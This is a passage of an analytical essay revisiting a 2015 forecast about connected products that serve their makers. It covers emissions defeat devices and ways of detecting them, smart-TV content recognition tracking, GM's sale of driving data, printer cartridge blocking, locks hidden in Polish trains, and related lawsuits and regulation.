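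The EPA drew the same lesson. After September 2015 it began testing vehicles with driving cycles it did not announce in advance, and these tests led it to suspect Cummins. The European Union has required road tests for new car models since September 2017. These tests are less predictable, but they still have limits on temperature, altitude and duration, and a maker could weaken emissions controls just outside those limits. They also allowed cars to emit 2.1 times the laboratory limit for NOx at first, and 1.43 times later.

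Rinesi predicted that the cheats would be "hard to catch", and they were at least slow to catch. Volkswagen sold its US cars for about seven years before the notice of violation, and Cummins's first suspect trucks were more than a decade old when the company settled. The 1998 Ford case moved faster, as Ford stopped selling the vans in March 1997, when the EPA raised the problem. These are only the cheats that somebody found, and the later cases add to the list without showing how many remain undetected.

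### A mathematical test for cheating

A group of computer scientists has tried to turn the idea behind road testing into a definition. *Is your software on dope?* (2017) introduced the term "software doping" for programs that a maker has secretly built to work against the interests of the user or the public. *Doping Tests for Cyber-Physical Systems* (2019) points out that the maker wants such code there, unlike a bug, so somebody else has to find it in the finished product.

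The definition that has proved most useful for cars is called robust cleanness. It starts from a standard input, such as the speed profile of the official test, and asks what happens when the input changes a little. In symbols, a program P is clean if, for every standard input i and every other input i′,

distance(i, i′) ≤ κ₁ implies distance(P(i), P(i′)) ≤ κ₂.

Here κ₁ is how far the tester may depart from the official profile, and κ₂ is how much the emissions may change as a result. As an invented example, suppose the tester may vary the speed by up to 15 km/h and NOx may rise by up to 100 milligrams per kilometre. If a car emits 80 milligrams per kilometre in the official test and 300 when the tester varies the speed within that range, the increase is 220, so the car fails. The tester doesn't need to inspect the engine computer's software, so the test can be used even where software locks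 and the laws protecting them prevent inspection.

*Conformance Relations and Hyperproperties for Doping Detection in Time and Space* (2020) tested the approach on a real diesel car. The tests allowed deviations of 15 km/h in speed and two seconds in timing, because a human driver never follows a profile exactly and a definition that required perfect timing would have missed more of the doping. The car's NOx emissions were almost twice as high in the hot half of the experiments as in the initial cold part. Emission control systems normally work better once warm, and the researchers could find no physical explanation for the increase.

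A failed test of this kind is strong evidence that the car does not behave as it should, but it doesn't prove intent, which is what the English court wanted. A passed test proves less, because the tester can try only a few of the possible variations and the result depends on how far they may stray from the official profile. *Facets of Software Doping* (2018) points out that Volkswagen's software would count as clean under a definition that considered only the official laboratory inputs, so the definition must also cover inputs within a reasonable distance of them. Even then, if testers may vary the speed by up to 15 km/h from the official profile, a car that runs clean within that range and dirty outside it will pass every permitted test. Widening the range helps, but cars without cheating software then start to fail, because driving harder produces more NOx. Someone has to choose the limits,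 and if regulators publish them, a manufacturer can program around them.

### Reading the code after all

Rinesi thought it unfeasible to find malicious behaviour by reading code. Contag and colleagues ran a search program on about 900 versions of engine software and found a potential defeat device in more than 400, spanning eight years. Without running the code, the program looked for the comparison of distance with time that Volkswagen used to recognise a test, then checked the stored curves against official test profiles. The devices are only "potential" because finding the routine in a file does not show that it was switched on in a car that someone bought.

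They found a second, cruder device in the Fiat 500X, which relied on a timer. About 26 minutes and 40 seconds after the engine started, the software cut back the cleaning of the part that traps NOx. The European laboratory test lasted just under 20 minutes. Truck engines in the 1990s used much the same idea, and a search for Volkswagen's distance curves would have missed it.

Rinesi's "unfeasible" therefore applies to certifying a whole program as honest, but not to finding a known trick. An investigator who has seen a problem with a car on the road also knows roughly where to look. Regulators have a further advantage because US law requires makers to disclose any software function that could affect the emission controls. According to the EPA, about 330,000 of the Cummins trucks contained software that was not a defeat device and produced no extra pollution, but the company still broke the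 law by failing to disclose it. Under such a rule, the regulator only has to find an undisclosed function, not prove what it was for.

### What European law now forbids

European Union law on household appliances now covers much of what Rinesi's essay describes, though not because of the essay. The 2017 energy-label regulation bans products that automatically change their performance under test conditions to get a better result. Ecodesign rules, which set minimum standards for the products themselves, have included similar bans since 2019 for televisions, refrigerators, washing machines and other appliances. These rules explicitly mention products that recognise the test conditions or the test cycle. A broader 2024 ecodesign regulation extends the ban to any products the EU chooses to cover in future.

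The same laws cover software updates. Under the 2017 regulation, a supplier must get the customer's explicit consent to an update that would worsen any figure on the energy label, and must let the customer refuse without an avoidable loss of functions. The 2019 rules add that no update may make a product fall below the legal minimum. Rinesi had imagined updates silently bringing "new lies", but on paper, makers can no longer use a silent update to worsen an appliance's energy use.

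The rules are hard to enforce because national authorities normally check an appliance by repeating the official test. Under the 2019 rules, anyone judging whether an update has made a product worse should use the same test standard that the maker originally used. A television that detected the test before the update would presumably still detect it afterwards, and pass. The authorities would need altered tests like the ones that ANTICSS tried, but a maker can more easily dispute the result of an altered test in court. The update rules also protect only the figures that the maker has to declare, such as energy use. They don't cover an update that leaves those figures unchanged but alters what a television reports about the people watching it.

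## Do connected products serve their makers rather than their owners?

Some televisions were already sending out data about their viewers when Rinesi wrote his essay. They used automatic content recognition (ACR), which Samsung and LG began building into their sets in 2012 and 2013 and Vizio and Roku adopted in 2014, according to *Watching TV with the Second-Party* (Anselmi, Callejo and colleagues, 2024). Televisions with ACR are probably the best-documented case of connected products serving their makers.

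### How a television identifies what is on screen

ACR works much like Shazam, the phone app that identifies a song from a few seconds of sound. The television samples its own picture or sound at short intervals and turns each sample into a fingerprint, a short code calculated from the content. It sends these codes in batches to a server, which compares them with a library of known programmes, films and advertisements. When a code matches, the company learns what the household was watching and when, and can sell this information or use it to target advertisements.

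LG's documents give a sampling interval of 10 milliseconds, and Samsung's give 500 milliseconds. Anselmi and colleagues tested both brands in Britain and the United States. In Britain, the LG contacted its server every 15 seconds and the Samsung every minute.

Because the television fingerprints what reaches the screen, it can also track people who use it only as a monitor. The LG exchanged about 4.8 megabytes with its ACR server during an hour of British broadcast television, and 4.3 megabytes with a laptop or games console plugged in. The figure fell to about 0.26 megabytes on Netflix or YouTube, the same as when the set was idle on its home screen. The researchers suppose that copyright or contracts explain the exception, which would mean that Netflix is better protected from this tracking than the television's owner.

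In those tests, opting out stopped all contact with the ACR servers. To opt out, the researchers changed every available advertising and tracking setting, eleven on the LG and six on the Samsung.

A larger study by researchers at Northeastern University, *Watching the Watchers* (2026), was less reassuring. They tested 12 televisions from ten manufacturers, covering the operating systems on about 95% of American smart televisions. In 5,943 experiments, a control computer played the same material on every set in ten viewing situations, first with ACR on and then after the researchers had opted out. They identified the ACR servers by looking for traffic that changed with what was on screen.

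Most of the televisions stopped contacting these servers after the opt-out, but Samsung, Roku and Vizio sets did not, according to anoni.net's *Automatic content recognition on smart TVs* (2026), which summarises The Verge's reporting on the study. Samsung's traffic fell but did not stop, and Vizio's did not change. On the two sets that ran Roku's system, recognition continued on Roku's own channel. TCL, which made one of these sets, mentions this in its menus, but Roku does not.

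The televisions encrypt nearly all of this traffic, so the researchers could not confirm that it contained viewing data. Vizio says it consisted of routine diagnostics, and Samsung says its sets stop collecting viewing data immediately. Continued traffic to an ACR server is suspicious but doesn't prove that the set is still tracking anyone. Even researchers in a laboratory can end up in the position Rinesi described, unable to confirm or dismiss a suspicion.

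The researchers learned more about Vidaa, the system on Hisense and some Toshiba sets, because its messages were unprotected. In three hours they collected data from more than a million televisions in other people's homes. Each message contained an audio fingerprint, the input in use and an identifier that the owner cannot reset. Vidaa has since added a login requirement. Morales (2026), in *Researcher exposes how Hisense smart TVs fingerprint what you watch*, reported that Hisense sets send a 72-bit audio code every 2.7 seconds, even after the owner turns off personalised advertisements.

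### Vizio and the Texas lawsuits

Vizio's case matches Rinesi's prediction about silent updates almost exactly. In 2017 the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency, and New Jersey's attorney general accused the company of collecting viewing data from 11 million televisions without proper notice and selling it to advertising companies. Vizio had turned on automatic content recognition (ACR) by default and had used remote updates to add it to older sets sold without it, as InternetUA's *Смарт-телевізори стежать за тим, що ви дивитеся* (2026) recounts. The FTC dated the tracking to February 2014, so the near-future risk Rinesi described was already happening when his essay appeared in 2015.

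Vizio paid $2.2 million, or 20 cents a television, and agreed to obtain clear consent in future. Even Ford's 1998 penalty was higher, at $42 a van. Viewers later won a separate $17 million settlement from Vizio, but the official penalty was too small to deter a company that earned more than 20 cents from each set's data.

In December 2025 Texas sued Sony, Samsung, LG, Hisense and TCL over the same technology. On 5 January 2026 a court ordered Samsung to stop collecting Texans' viewing data, but it withdrew the order a day later, according to CyberInsider (2026). Samsung settled on 26 February and promised clear consent screens, Bloomberg Government's *Samsung Updates Privacy Notice to End Paxton TV Spying Lawsuit* (2026) reported. According to FOX 26 Houston's *Samsung updates TV data consent settings after Texas sues over 'spying'*, the company maintained that its earlier notices had complied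 with Texas rules and that "Samsung TVs do not spy on consumers". LG settled in May and agreed to show owners a pop-up explaining the data collection, according to FOX 4's *LG to alert smart TV users of data collection*. The cases against Sony, Hisense and TCL were still open in July.

### Cars that report to insurers

General Motors (GM) sold data from drivers enrolled in Smart Driver, a feature it presented as a way to encourage safer driving. The data covered where people went, how often they sped and how hard they braked. GM recorded it as often as every three seconds, according to Fortune (2025). The buyers included the data brokers LexisNexis Risk Solutions and Verisk, which could pass the data to insurers, which could then charge riskier drivers more, as Michigan Public's *General Motors agrees to not sell driver behavior data for five years* (2026) explains. GM closed the programme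 less than two months after The New York Times exposed it.

The FTC alleged that GM had collected data from millions of vehicles without adequate notice or consent. Its order, which became final in January 2026, bans GM for five years from giving drivers' location and behaviour data to consumer reporting agencies, which include these brokers. According to the law firm Frankfurt Kurnit Klein & Selz, the FTC said drivers often did not understand that they were enrolled.

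Driving data can do more harm than television viewing data. Advertisers can use viewing data to show someone unwanted advertisements, but insurers can use data about how someone brakes to raise the price of car insurance, which drivers are legally required to buy. Careful drivers might benefit from the same data, but GM's failure to ask drivers first weakens that argument.

### Updates that change a product after sale

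On 13 September 2016, many HP OfficeJet printers stopped accepting ink cartridges with other companies' chips. HP had distributed the software responsible about six months earlier, set to start blocking the cartridges on that date. HP said it was protecting its intellectual property and its customers from copied chips. After protests, it offered an optional update that removed the block.

The delay would have helped HP escape notice, though nobody has shown that HP chose it for that purpose. An owner or inspector who tested the printer in June would have found nothing wrong, and an owner whose cartridge failed in September had little reason to connect the failure with an update from the spring. HP later paid $1.5 million to settle a US class action, and Italy's competition authority fined it €10 million in 2020. The company kept the feature, under the name "dynamic security", and now discloses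 it to buyers.

In autumn 2025, a Samsung update began placing advertisements on the door screens of Family Hub refrigerators in the United States, which had cost their owners roughly $1,800 to $3,500. Earlier that year, the company had said it had no plans to do this. The EU's energy rules for updates would not obviously help a European owner in the same position. Because the advertisements were easy to see, the case fits Rinesi's later forecast of an "advertising platform" better than his essay, which was mostly about concealment.

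Some LG computer monitors are another example. Bode (2026) reports in Techdirt that they had installed an app on connected computers along with driver updates since at least 2024. Some of the computers then displayed pop-up advertisements for McAfee's security software.

### Trains that stopped at a rival's workshop

The strongest evidence for Rinesi's claim about sabotage comes from Poland. The Lower Silesian Railway bought Impuls trains from the manufacturer Newag and later hired an independent company, SPS, to overhaul them. After servicing, the trains would not start. When SPS coupled a working train to one of them to tow it away, the working train stopped too, according to RAILTARGET. Another workshop, in Szczecin, had the same trouble. More than half the trains ended up out of service, and the railway had to change its timetable. Newag blamed a "safety system", which 20,000 pages of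 documentation did not mention.

SPS faced penalties of several thousand złoty a day for the delay, so it hired Dragon Sector, a group of security researchers, to read the software in the trains' control computers. In 2023 the group reported finding hidden locks. One version disabled a train that had stood still for about ten days, as it would during long maintenance work. Another contained the map coordinates of competitors' workshops and disabled trains that spent time there. They found such locks in most of the roughly 30 trains they examined.

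Newag denied all the allegations. In a statement quoted by Railway Supply, it said "Our software is clean" and accused competitors of an illegal smear campaign. It sued SPS and the researchers for copyright infringement and damage to its reputation, seeking about €1.4 million. The copyright case opened in Warsaw on 28 August 2024. Woźniak reports in *Newag admits* that Newag conceded the researchers had not modified the trains' software. This makes it harder to argue that the researchers introduced the locks, but it does not establish who did.

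Krechetov and Savenkova reported that SPS was preparing a counterclaim and that Poland's competition authority and prosecutors had taken up the matter. No judgment appears to have been reported yet on whether Newag was responsible.

If the researchers are right, the trains' behaviour was fully strategic, since it depended on where they were and, by implication, on who was repairing them. But, as with Volkswagen, the Internet of Things played little part. Dragon Sector said nobody could update the trains' software remotely, according to Railway Technology.

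### The Colorado thermostats

On 30 August 2022, with temperatures above 90 °F (32 °C), about 22,000 households in Colorado could not turn up their air conditioning. Their electricity supplier, Xcel Energy, had raised their thermostat settings and locked them for several hours because a power plant failure had left it short of electricity. Some people reported indoor temperatures as high as 88 °F.

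The customers had all joined a voluntary scheme that paid them $100 for enrolling and $25 a year afterwards to let Xcel adjust their thermostats when demand was high. They could normally override the change, but the terms let Xcel prevent this in an emergency, which it had not done before in the scheme's six years. So the owners had agreed to the lock, though many had probably forgotten or never noticed that term. Preventing a blackout is also a much better reason to take control from owners than selling advertisements, and the households that gave up control benefited too.

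This is about as close as any well-documented case comes to Rinesi's air conditioner, which secretly penalised a rival's thermostat. But Xcel acted openly, under a contract, and treated every brand in the scheme alike. No public case seems to match his self-driving car that gives way to more expensive models.

In December 2017, after tests of iPhone speeds had aroused suspicion, Apple admitted that its updates had deliberately slowed older phones with worn batteries. It said this prevented sudden shutdowns, and it later agreed to pay up to $500 million to settle a US lawsuit. Owners had long joked that Apple did something like this to sell new phones, but the company's admission confirmed only the slowdown, not that motive.

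### Hidden, or in the terms of use?

Companies disclosed much of this conduct, at least on paper, whereas Rinesi had expected most of it to be illegal and hidden. Roku's policy allows it to keep and share data it collected before an owner opted out. Anselmi and colleagues found that they had to accept a television's terms and privacy policy to use most of its functions. Regulators can often start finding out what these products do by reading the terms.

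Much of this conduct may also be lawful. A federal judge in California dismissed more than a dozen wiretapping and privacy claims from a proposed class action over Sony's televisions, leaving two, according to Law360's *Sony Must Face Trimmed Suit Over Smart TV Data Collection*. The judge held that the plaintiffs had not adequately pleaded the dismissed claims, which is not a finding that Sony's conduct was legal. Still, a maker has less need to deceive anyone if it has a fair chance of winning in court.

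Disclosure is a weaker defence when a company's statements are hard to reconcile. Samsung told The Verge in 2026 that its televisions do not capture screenshots or video recordings, but its privacy policy for Taiwan, dated 2024, mentions transferring "video snippets" to determine what people watch. Different regions or dates might explain the discrepancy, but an ordinary buyer could hardly be expected to work that out. RTINGS.com's *Why Smart TVs Track What You Watch* (2026) sensibly argues that exchanging data for a cheaper television is defensible only if buyers understand the exchange. According to the FTC, GM's drivers often did not understand how their own data was being exchanged.

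Updates also greatly benefit owners, and Rinesi says little about this. In autumn 2016 attackers used a program called Mirai, which tried a short list of factory passwords, to take over large numbers of cameras, video recorders and home routers and attack internet infrastructure. O'Reilly's *The Internet of Risky Things* opens with this episode. In October Mirai helped to overwhelm Dyn, a company that directed traffic to websites, and many people lost access to Twitter and Netflix for hours. Many of the devices had no practical way to receive a repair. Updates from their makers would have made both the owners and everyone else safer.

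The essay discusses neither the neglect by makers nor the malice by outsiders that harmed Mirai's victims. It has since become harder to separate the role of makers from that of outsiders. In July 2025 Google sued the operators of BadBox 2.0, a network of more than 10 million hijacked devices, mostly cheap televisions and streaming boxes. Some had malicious software on them before the buyer opened the package, and a buyer has no obvious way to tell whether the factory, a supplier or a criminal further along the chain put it there.

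### Justified and mistaken suspicion

Surveys suggest the "vague dread" is real. In a 2019 survey of six countries for Consumers International and the Internet Society, 63% of people found the way connected devices collected data "creepy". A 2023 Pew survey found that 81% of US adults were concerned about how companies used the data they collected, and 67% understood little or nothing of what companies did with it. Pew asked about companies in general, not only those that make connected products, but worrying without knowing the details is close to what Rinesi meant by "vague".

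Fear of connected products has not stopped people from buying them. About 82% of American households now have a smart television capable of automatic content recognition (ACR), according to *Watching the Watchers*. Most of the experts Pew Research Center canvassed in 2017 worried about attacks and privacy but expected people to keep connecting more things anyway.

Tests have given little support to the most familiar suspicion, that phones secretly listen to conversations to choose advertisements. In 2018 researchers at Northeastern University and colleagues examined 17,260 Android apps and found none that secretly recorded sound and sent it out, but they found some that sent images or video of the screen to other companies. The study could have missed some eavesdropping, because software was operating the phones and because an app could have turned speech into text on the phone before sending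 it.

In a more direct experiment in 2019, the security company Wandera played pet food advertisements to an iPhone and a Samsung phone for 30 minutes a day over three days and kept identical phones in a silent room. The phones in the noisy room showed no related advertisements and no unusual use of data or battery. The trial was small, but constant recording should have left some trace. Advertisers usually don't need such recordings, because they already learn a great deal from searches, purchases and location.

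Companies have sometimes encouraged the belief themselves. In 2023 the news site 404 Media found Cox Media Group, an American media company, advertising a service called "Active Listening" that supposedly targeted people by what they said near their devices. When reporters asked about it, the company said it did not listen to conversations. It may have been exaggerating to its customers.

Suspicions of eavesdropping are harder to dismiss for televisions because many of them analyse sound. LG told The Verge that its automatic content recognition (ACR) takes fingerprints from the set's internal sound circuitry, so it recognises the programme and not the people talking over it. The Portuguese technology site TEK Notícias has reported tests in which LG sets stored audio while offline. *Smart TVs study suggests opting out of data tracking doesn't always work* (TechRadar, 2026) reported that LG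 denies spying on its customers and that a consumer association has asked the Portuguese courts to investigate.
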